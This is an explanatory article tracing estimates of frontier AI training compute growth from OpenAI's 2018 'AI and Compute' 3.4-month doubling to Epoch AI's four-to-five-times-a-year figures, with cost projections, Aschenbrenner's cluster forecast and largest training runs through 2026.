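# The growth of frontier training compute, from OpenAI's "AI and Compute" to Epoch AI's estimates

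## What OpenAI measured in 2018

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. During training, a program feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine what it does) to reduce the error. With billions of parameters and trillions of words, the operations add up to some of the largest calculations anyone performs. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, was an early and influential measurement of how training compute had grown. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012.

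Training compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Speed relates to training compute roughly as kilowatts relate to kilowatt-hours, so a slow chip that runs for a year can do the same work as a fast one that runs for a week. OpenAI had this analogy in mind when it chose its unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second kept up for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

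Training compute also excludes inference, the operations a finished model performs each time someone uses it. In 2018 OpenAI believed that inference took up most of the world's neural-network computing. It still focused on the compute used to train a single model, because it thought this number was the most likely to track how powerful the best models were. The capacity of the biggest data centre was a poorer guide, because researchers could not yet spread one training run over all of its chips.

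Forecasters track training compute because it is easier to measure than the other two inputs to AI progress, better algorithms and better data, and because it correlates with performance. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as a power of the compute used to train it. Their exponent of 0.05 means that ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. That gain is small, but the relation held across eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), though Kaplan and colleagues expected it to flatten eventually. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, attributes about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to greater scale.

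Growth rates in this field come in two forms. One is the doubling time, the other the annual factor by which compute multiplies, and a formula converts between them:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(annual factor)

Growing tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months. Moore's law, usually stated as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, amounts to a factor of only 1.4 a year.

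### Counting operations and counting chips

When developers do not publish their training compute, outsiders have to reconstruct it, and OpenAI used two methods that later researchers took over. The first counts the operations in the model itself:

training compute = operations in one forward pass × 3 × number of examples × number of passes through the data

In the forward pass, the model turns an example into an output. The backward pass then works out how to change each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the computer must calculate, for every layer, both how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each calculation takes about as much work as the forward pass, so adding the forward pass itself gives the factor of three.

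The second method ignores the model and looks at the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their advertised peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and each other. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for graphics chips (GPUs). Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a typical range of 30 to 50% for large training runs.

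OpenAI worked one example both ways: AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won a major competition in 2012. Its training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, and a forward pass took about 0.75 billion paired additions and multiplications, each worth two FLOP:

1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP ≈ 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

(The rounded inputs actually multiply to 4.9 × 10^17; the published result is 4.7.) For the other method, AlexNet's developers had reported five to six days of training on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s:

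2 × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two answers are within 10% of each other, and AlexNet was not a lucky case. OpenAI published both estimates for five systems.

| System | Task | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Counting chip time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
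| VGG | image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 | speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | automated network design | 22 | 31 |

The widest gap is a factor of 1.4. OpenAI aimed only to be accurate within a factor of two to three, and it confirmed most of the figures with the people who built the systems.

### The shortcut for language models

For language models the first method shrinks to a single line. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so two operations, and the backward pass adds four more. Kaplan and colleagues therefore put the cost at about six operations per parameter per token:

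training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This is the "6ND" rule, with N for parameters and D for tokens. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, more than 600,000 times AlexNet's total. The rule leaves out the attention operation, in which a model relates the tokens of a text to one another. Brown and colleagues judged that attention typically used less than 10% of total compute in the models they analysed.

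The rule is still standard in 2026, with adjustments. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so N must count only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, and estimates 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 17 trillion tokens. Using all 400 billion would overstate the figure thirtyfold.

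Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts at a task and learns from the results, needs a different multiplier. Generating the attempts takes two operations per parameter per token, and training on them takes six. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore uses a factor of eight, or ten if a second copy of the model checks each attempt. An estimate based only on parameters and pretraining tokens leaves out this compute.

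### Fifteen systems and a fitted line

Amodei and Hernandez plotted 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in late 2017. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), the source of that count, later found slower growth in a larger dataset. Amodei and Hernandez included a result only if it was relatively well known, used a lot of compute for its time, and came with enough published detail for an estimate. Their trend line therefore describes the well-known projects that used the most compute, not AI research in general.

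Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet in September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. That is consistent with a doubling time of 3.4 months. A 300,000-fold increase is 18.2 doublings, which would take about 62 months at that rate, and the two systems are 61 months apart. Doubling every 3.4 months also means growing about 11.5-fold a year, which OpenAI rounded to "roughly a factor of 10".

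Errors in the individual estimates are very unlikely to have produced the trend. If the figures for AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero were each wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the doubling time between them would still be between 2.9 and 4.1 months.

The choice of systems is a weaker part of the analysis. The chart has only 15 points, so decisions about what to include and how to count it matter. DQN, an early DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, is included at 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, some 200 times less than AlexNet, which seems inconsistent with the criterion that systems use a lot of compute for their time. The point for Neural Architecture Search adds up the training of 12,800 separate networks, although the stated aim was to measure the compute behind a single model. For Google's translation system, OpenAI knew the chip time only for a smaller version. It multiplied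 that figure by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100, so the scaling alone could put the estimate off by a factor of three.

OpenAI divided the record into four periods:

- Before 2012, researchers rarely used GPUs for machine learning, and none of the results on the chart would have been easy to achieve.
- From 2012 to 2014, most results came from one to eight GPUs and took 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days.
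- From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 faster GPUs and took 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. Adding still more chips brought diminishing returns.
- In 2016 and 2017, new techniques loosened that limit, at least for some applications. Researchers processed far more examples at once, or had many copies of a program play games in parallel, on specialised chips with faster connections.

The doubling time is quoted as both 3.4 and 3.5 months because OpenAI corrected the post. Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018), a news report from the day after publication, compares the 3.5-month figure with an 18-month Moore's law. The forecasting group AI Impacts preserved the post's original wording, which has the same two figures, and the original chart's caption, which gives a fitted doubling time of 3.43 months. The post's opening sentence now has 3.4 months and a two-year Moore's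 law, and in OpenAI's feed it carries a marker for a correction footnote. The underlying fit was evidently 3.43 months all along. A doubling time of 3.4 months means 11.5-fold growth per year, and 3.5 months means 10.8-fold, a difference well within the uncertainty of the data.

### The addendum on 1959 to 2012

Sevilla and colleagues record that in November 2019 Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever extended the chart backwards with ten older papers. The series now began with the perceptron of 1959, an ancestor of today's neural networks, and included systems such as the backgammon program TD-Gammon. Compute doubled about every two years until 2012, close to Moore's law, and every 3.4 months after that.

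The old figures are rough because many early papers left out details of their hardware, and OpenAI aimed only at the right order of magnitude. Errors of that size are far too small to explain the difference between a two-year doubling time and a 3.4-month one. "AI and Compute" also notes that the booms and busts in AI funding had little visible effect on the compute used by learning systems, though its data excluded expert systems, the hand-written rule programs that had attracted much of the early money.

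Hao (2019) reported the addendum in *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising*, with a headline claim that the need for computing power was growing "seven times faster" than before. That number is the ratio of the two doubling times, 24 months and 3.4 months. It is unrelated to the sevenfold figure in OpenAI's post, which is the total growth that a two-year doubling time would have produced since 2012, compared with the actual 300,000-fold growth. Hao also noted that the chart left out the newest prominent systems, including the language models BERT and GPT-2. The data for the modern era still ended in 2017, so in late 2019 the 3.4-month figure described growth only through that year.

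### What the authors concluded

Amodei and Hernandez attributed the growth mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them, and secondarily to better chips. Synced reported that hardware development was the main cause, but OpenAI's worked examples support Amodei and Hernandez's account. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for 5.5 days, while Neural Architecture Search used 800 GPUs for 28 days. The second run used roughly 5,400 times as much compute. The number of chips accounts for a factor of 400, the longer run for a factor of five, and the chips' higher peak speed for a factor of about 2.7.

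"AI and Compute" said that more compute seemed to improve performance predictably within many current domains, but sometimes only exposed the shortcomings of existing algorithms. It also listed important results that had needed very little compute. The original transformer, introduced in a 2017 paper and the basis of GPT-3 and most language models since, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero in the same year. Among the reactions that Synced collected, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai called the argument backwards. He said researchers use whatever machines they can get, so the chart showed only that more machines had become available. I think OpenAI's reading and Howard's are compatible if "willing to pay" is part of what made the machines available, but his objection does apply to any inference from the chart to progress in AI.

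OpenAI warned against assuming that the growth would soon stop, and saw room for several more years of it. It said that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but that the mere possibility of rapid gains was reason enough to start work on safety and malicious use at once. It expected cost to end the growth in parallel chips eventually, and physics to end the gains in chip efficiency. The largest runs of 2018 used hardware with a purchase price in the single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI judged the absolute limits to be "far away". But if spending alone had to supply a tenfold increase every year, a run on $5 million of hardware would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years.

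## How the 3.4-month doubling gave way to four to five times a year

### When the money would run out

Falling chip prices could offset only a small part of this growth. In July 2018, two months after OpenAI's post, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) calculated how long the growth could last. It put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary experiments, at about $10 million. The price of a computation had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the long run, but recently only tenfold every 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

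Carey then set two spending ceilings. A private company might spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project. Costs would reach the first ceiling in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the second in 5 to 6. Specialised chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper would add only three or four years, so Carey expected the trend to end within 3.5 to 10 years, between early 2022 and mid-2028. (The calculation mistakenly uses 0.97, the number of years per tenfold rise in compute, as the number of tenfold rises per year. Correcting this brings the $200 billion ceiling four to six months closer.) OpenAI's Greg Brockman had just told a House committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing hardware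 technology, which Carey called a bold prediction.

Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated what training runs would cost if OpenAI's trend continued. Their report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is also titled *AI and Compute*. They used Google's cloud price for its AI chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day, and assumed that the chips always ran at peak speed to keep their estimates low. A run on the trendline would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. The cost would pass that of the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion), in October 2022, that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023, and the GDP of the United States in June 2026.

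Cheaper chips would have only slightly delayed the date when the cost passed US GDP. It would fall in November 2026 if a dollar bought twice as much compute every four years, and in May 2027 if that happened every two years. Errors in the spending benchmarks also make little difference. Lohn and Musser put the Apollo programme's annual cost at 2.2% of GDP, while Carey put NASA's at its peak at about 0.5%. At a 3.4-month doubling, this fourfold difference shifts the date when the cost reaches the benchmark by about seven months.

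Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and perhaps already had. By their own numbers, it had broken by May 2020, when GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train and the trendline stood at 20,000, two and a half doublings higher. They also wrote that the doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, which is hard to reconcile with that gap. Had the trend continued, it would have reached nearly 5 × 10^29 FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4, which the company xAI released that month, had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a thousandth of that amount.

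### A stall or a slower trend

In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's chart and found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, according to Sevilla and colleagues' summary. But AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than nearly every other model in 2017, and starting the comparison there can make it look as if growth almost stopped afterward.

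A larger dataset showed slower growth. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022 that had over 1,000 citations, historical importance, a major advance in performance or notable real-world use. For systems from 2020 onwards, which were too new to have gathered citations, they relied on their own judgment. They found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months between AlexNet and February 2022, growing by a factor of about 4.3 a year.

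They also fitted a line to OpenAI's period alone and found a doubling time of 3.7 months. This was close to OpenAI's 3.4 months, even though they used twice as many systems and chose them by criteria that did not require large amounts of compute. OpenAI's choice of 15 systems therefore made little difference.

| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
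| September 2012 to December 2017 | all | 31 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) |
| | ordinary | 24 | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) |
| | very large, from September 2015 | 7 | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | all | 62 | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) |
| | ordinary | 47 | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) |
| | very large | 15 | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | all | 93 | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) |

The interval for OpenAI's period includes 5.7 months, so these data alone do not firmly establish that the overall trend slowed.

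Sevilla and colleagues offered two explanations for the difference. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, or a separate group of very large systems may have emerged in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, when a few companies started to spend far more than anyone had before. In the second case, OpenAI's line would have started among ordinary systems and ended among the very large ones, making it steeper than the trend for ordinary systems.

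The single-trend explanation has a problem, because compute doubled every 5.7 months over the whole period, more slowly than in either part (every 3.7 months before December 2017 and every 4.5 months afterwards). This is possible only because the later fitted line starts at about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, twenty times below where the earlier one ends, at about 10^21. Nobody cut their training runs by that much, so the drop probably reflects a larger share of small systems in the later data.

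Sevilla and colleagues preferred the idea of a separate group, partly because it fitted the years after 2017 better. Ordinary systems grew at about the same rate before and after. However, the team picked out the very large systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced the selection. They said they were not confident in the distinction. With other thresholds, the training compute of the very large systems of 2016 to 2022 still doubled every 10 to 12 months.

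Even when the largest systems are treated as a separate group, the doubling time of their training compute rose from 3.0 months to 8.7. Sevilla and colleagues suggested that the causes might include the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting one model across many chips, limited budgets, and large models that companies kept to themselves. The spending ceilings in Carey's argument cannot have been the cause. Outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, AlphaStar (DeepMind's StarCraft program of 2019) at $12 million and GPT-3 at $4.6 million. These estimates are rough, but they are hundreds of times smaller than $20 billion, and they fall over time.

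### Two Go programs

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both published by DeepMind in 2017, account for much of the apparent rapid growth in training compute before that year and the apparent slowdown after it. Epoch AI at one time estimated that each took over 10^23 FLOP to train, more than ten times as much as any earlier system. Including them steepens a trend line that ends in 2017 and flattens one that begins there.

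Sevilla and colleagues measured how the two programs affect the trend among record-setters, the systems that used more compute than any before them. For 2016 to 2022, their table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months with the two programs and 7.5 months without them, though their text gives a year with them. Excluding the programs also raises the share of variation that the trend line explains from 66% to 93%. The number of records rises from seven to nine, because systems that came after AlphaGo Zero but used less compute now count.

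The figures for the two programs have since changed drastically. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20, and its table includes no explanation for the change. OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero was about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about 250 times as high. Epoch AI may now be leaving out the simulated games that the programs played to generate training data, which took up most of their compute.

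By the new figure, AlphaGo Zero used about 1,400 times as much compute as AlexNet, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 300,000 times. The doubling time between the two systems would then be 5.8 months. Growth in the early years was still rapid, though. The same table lists AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, at 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP in January 2016. That is 4,000 times AlexNet's total after 40 months, or a doubling every 3.3 months.

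### Epoch AI's estimate of May 2024

In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis in the 2022 paper, which it counts as its own earlier work, with 333 estimates for notable models since 2010, up from 98. Training compute for these models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. The rate since February 2022 was 4.4, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8, so two years of data were too few to show whether the rate had changed.

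Because notable models include many small ones, Epoch AI measured growth at the frontier using only models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. It found growth of 5.3 times a year since 2010 (4.9 to 5.7). The choice of ten has little effect, since any cut-off from 5 to 20 gives a rate between 5.15 and 5.44. The older definition of a large model, based on how far its training compute exceeded that of others of its time, would have given 3.7.

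A single line fits the frontier badly, however, because growth slowed around 2018. The estimated rate after that depends on whether the fit includes the two AlphaGo programs and whether it lets the trend jump to a new level at the break or only change slope.

| Growth per year after the break (90% interval) | Without AlphaGo Master and Zero | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Change of slope only | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) | 3.3 (2.8–4.1) |
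| Change of slope and a jump | 4.8 (3.8–6.0) | 4.4 (3.7–5.3) |

Epoch AI preferred 4.2 times a year, an estimate that leaves out the AlphaGo programs because they are unusual examples of machine learning and distort the trend by themselves. It described 3.3, the lowest of the four rates, as the best fit with them included, but 4.4 has the better score in its appendix. The appendix uses the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and a lower score is better. With the AlphaGo programs included, the fit with a jump, which gives 4.4, scores 195, and the fit without one, which gives 3.3, scores 201.

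The training compute of language models grew much faster, at 9.5 times a year (7.4 to 12.2) between June 2017, when the transformer appeared, and May 2024. Much of this growth came from catching up with other kinds of models. OpenAI's GPT-1 used 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP in June 2018, when the largest image models were already using hundreds of times more, and GPT-3 used 17,000 times as much as GPT-1 two years later. That pace could not continue once language models had become the largest models in the field. Epoch AI found that growth among the ten largest language models slowed in about mid-2020, to 5.0 times a year (3.1 to 7.3). A fitted trend that allows a jump in compute gives 6.7 times a year.

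Training compute for the leading companies' largest models grew at similar rates: 5.3 times a year at OpenAI, 4.9 at Google DeepMind and 7.1 at Meta, with wide intervals for OpenAI and Meta. Epoch AI summarized all this as growth of four to five times a year, or a doubling every 5.2 to 6 months. The range is a judgment about where several overlapping estimates cluster, not a confidence interval, and reasonable analysis choices can give results outside it, such as 3.3 or 6.7 times a year.

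Andrew Lohn had also found the slowdown in a 2023 report for CSET. To explain it, Epoch AI suggested that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation, but it fits the cost figures better than a spending ceiling does.

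### Testing the rate on GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

Epoch AI checked the range by starting from GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, and growing it forward to two later models. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 2.8 years after GPT-3. At four times a year, compute grows by a factor of about 48 in that time:

3 × 10^23 × 48 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra followed in December 2023, 3.5 years after GPT-3. The last column but one adds OpenAI's old doubling time for comparison.

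| Model | 4 times a year | 5 times a year | Doubling every 3.4 months | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | 4.0 × 10^25 | 8.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^25 |

Epoch AI rounds the first four projections to 1, 3, 4 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra each fall between the two projections for that model, and they imply growth of 4.5 and 4.3 times a year. Growth at OpenAI's rate would have overshot GPT-4's estimated compute by a factor of 14 and Gemini Ultra's by a factor of 33.

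This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the growth rates came from data that already included both models. Epoch AI also asked what a forecaster could have known in mid-2020. In the data up to then, training compute had been growing 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier models. Those rates would have put GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and Gemini Ultra between 2 × 10^25 and nearly 3 × 10^26. The estimates of the two models' actual compute lie within these ranges, but the range for Gemini Ultra spans a factor of 15. A forecaster in 2020 could have got the order of magnitude about right, but not known which rate would hold.

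The figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4 are uncertain too. Epoch AI classes its GPT-4 estimate as speculative because it relies on second-hand reports, and gives such estimates a 90% interval of a factor of 31 in either direction. Within that interval, compute could have grown by 1.3 to 16 times a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a range that includes OpenAI's old rate. The case for four to five times a year therefore rests on the fits to many models, where errors in individual estimates tend to cancel out.

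### The rate in November 2026

Newer data give similar estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives growth of five times a year since 2020 for the five largest language models, with a 90% interval of four to six times. This is a doubling every 5.2 months. For all notable models since 2010, Epoch AI gives a headline figure of 4.4 times a year and a regression result of 4.7 (4.3 to 5.2), based on 428 models.

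The move from "four to five" to "five" does not mean growth has sped up, because the new figure covers fewer models and a shorter period, and the older study had already found about five times a year for the largest language models after mid-2020. The difference from OpenAI's rate is much larger than it may seem from the doubling times. Over five years, growth of five times a year multiplies compute by about 3,000, while doubling every 3.4 months multiplies it by about 200,000.

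Epoch AI also puts the total increase since 2020 at roughly 10,000-fold. Growing that much at five times a year takes 5.7 years, about a year less than the time from January 2020 to November 2026. The newest models used to estimate the trend therefore probably date from 2025. Since then, developers have disclosed few of the figures needed to extend it.

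## Aschenbrenner's forecast and the record to December 2026

In June 2024, a month after Epoch AI's estimate appeared, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay on where the growth of AI would lead. He reasoned in orders of magnitude (OOMs), starting from GPT-4.

Aschenbrenner estimated that the training compute of the largest models grows by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, a factor of 3.2. He put the gains from better algorithms, which get the same performance from less compute, at roughly another 0.5 OOM a year. Together, these make what he called effective compute grow about tenfold a year. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", which brings out abilities a model already has through post-training (training done after a language model's first pass over its data), tools, and step-by-step reasoning. He compared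 GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. He reasoned that four more years at a similar pace should bring another jump of that size by 2027, to models that can do the work of an AI researcher.

Researchers can measure the growth rates in this argument, at least roughly, but the last step is an analogy. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law relates compute to a language model's loss, but it doesn't predict which abilities come with a lower loss.

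### From training compute to clusters

Aschenbrenner was most specific about hardware. In "IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he projected the size of the largest training clusters, which are sets of connected chips that can work on one training run. He measured each cluster in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity.

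| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| about 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| about 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam |
| about 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| about 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

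The first row is based on outside estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. An H100 does two to three times the work of an A100, which gives roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. At $1 per chip-hour, 25,000 A100s cost about $500 million over two to three years. Aschenbrenner used this figure instead of the more common $100 million, which covers only renting the chips for the training run. He argued that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, and that the developer also needs it for experiments, failed runs and other models. He assumed 1 kW of power per H100-equivalent. The later rows multiply the first by ten every two years.

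Aschenbrenner's forecast of 0.5 OOM a year is slower than Epoch AI's estimate of five times a year. Over the table's eight years, his rate multiplies compute by 10,000, while Epoch AI's would multiply it by 390,000. Some of that difference is reasonable, because developers can also train for longer, so clusters don't have to grow as fast as the compute used in training runs.

The largest clusters are now about as big as Aschenbrenner's table projected. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre in November 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Aschenbrenner's trend of 0.5 OOM a year, starting in August 2022 when GPT-4 finished training, gives 1.3 million for that month. The largest sites are also approaching 1 GW, as he expected. Clusters were behind the trend in mid-2025, when it gave about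 300,000 H100-equivalents and the largest training jobs with good public evidence used 100,000 to 150,000 chips.

The comparison slightly favors Aschenbrenner because Epoch AI's figure covers a whole site, whether or not all its chips work on one model. The conversion to H100-equivalents also matters. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines an H100-equivalent by advertised speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 1,979 trillion operations a second, but chips rarely reach their advertised speeds, and developers do not do all their training in 8-bit.

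The forecast in the next row looks harder to meet. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, when Aschenbrenner's trend would be at 5.1 million. The trend reaches 10 million in August 2028, so Hyperion would have to nearly triple in seven months. Another site could reach 10 million first, but gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so work on it would have had to start by mid-2026.

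### The largest training runs

Large clusters do not guarantee large training runs. Aschenbrenner's projection for mid-2025 was about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok 3 exceeded it, but Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, used 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP by the 6ND rule, about a sixth of the projection. Aschenbrenner's other two drivers were harder to check, because the results published by then are compatible with 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year for algorithms and 0.2 to 0.9 for post-training and tools.

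Epoch AI's faster rate also matched actual growth until mid-2025. Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which implies growth of 4.2 times a year since GPT-3. Continued growth of four to five times a year would give between 2.5 × 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP by December 2026. Nobody has published evidence of a training run that large.

| Largest training run by December 2026 | FLOP | Growth per year since GPT-3 |
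|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, if nothing has passed it | 5 × 10^26 | 3.1 |
| Outside guesses for models of 2026 | 10^27 | 3.5 |
| Lower end of Epoch AI's range | 2.5 × 10^27 | 4 |
| Upper end of Epoch AI's range | 10^28 | 5 |

The figures near 10^27 FLOP are only guesses. One, for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was based on the company's total computing capacity rather than on information about the training run.

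*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report, covers information that Anthropic released in early December 2026. It reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less. That limit includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*. Models at or near the frontier of capabilities therefore used less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute, and at most a twenty-fifth of what the trend would predict for the largest run.

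Vladimir Nesov, who has published his own estimates of model sizes, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above 10^26 operations. He used 3 × 10^26 as a working figure for Fable 5. He guessed 1.5 × 10^27 for Anthropic's next and larger model, having earlier expected 6 × 10^27 at lower precision. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, so that run will not count towards 2026.

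A shortage of chips explains the absence of giant training runs in 2025 better than their absence in 2026. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from late 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had started that year with around 500,000 GPUs, and did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. Such a run would have needed at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably about half of OpenAI's total, for three months, leaving fewer for its users and experiments. But by the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, on Epoch AI's central estimate, and 200,000 would have been about a ninth of them. Colossus 2 alone, at a utilisation of 33%, could perform 4 to 8 × 10^27 operations in three months, depending on the precision, which is enough for a run on Epoch AI's trendline.

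### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop mainly to post-training, which developers had found to be a better use of their chips than larger pre-training runs.

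Until 2024, most language models had received about 100 times as much pretraining as post-training. The methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimated that these methods could replace about nine-tenths of the pretraining. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind. The saving depends on the benchmark, and Epoch AI had little data with which to estimate it.

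OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and had both advantages. Epoch AI's explanation for why it didn't is that post-training takes a lot of carefully designed data and many experiments, which cost more on a larger model. OpenAI had too little time for this, because Anthropic's models were ahead in coding and customers had been waiting for a GPT-5 since 2023.

Later data support the account of post-training. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models, and Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, responded with Anthropic's own. Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a gain in ability at constant loss must come from something other than pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, both have a loss of about 0.904,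 and o1's successor, o3, has 0.902. Yet according to 机器之心, they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137.

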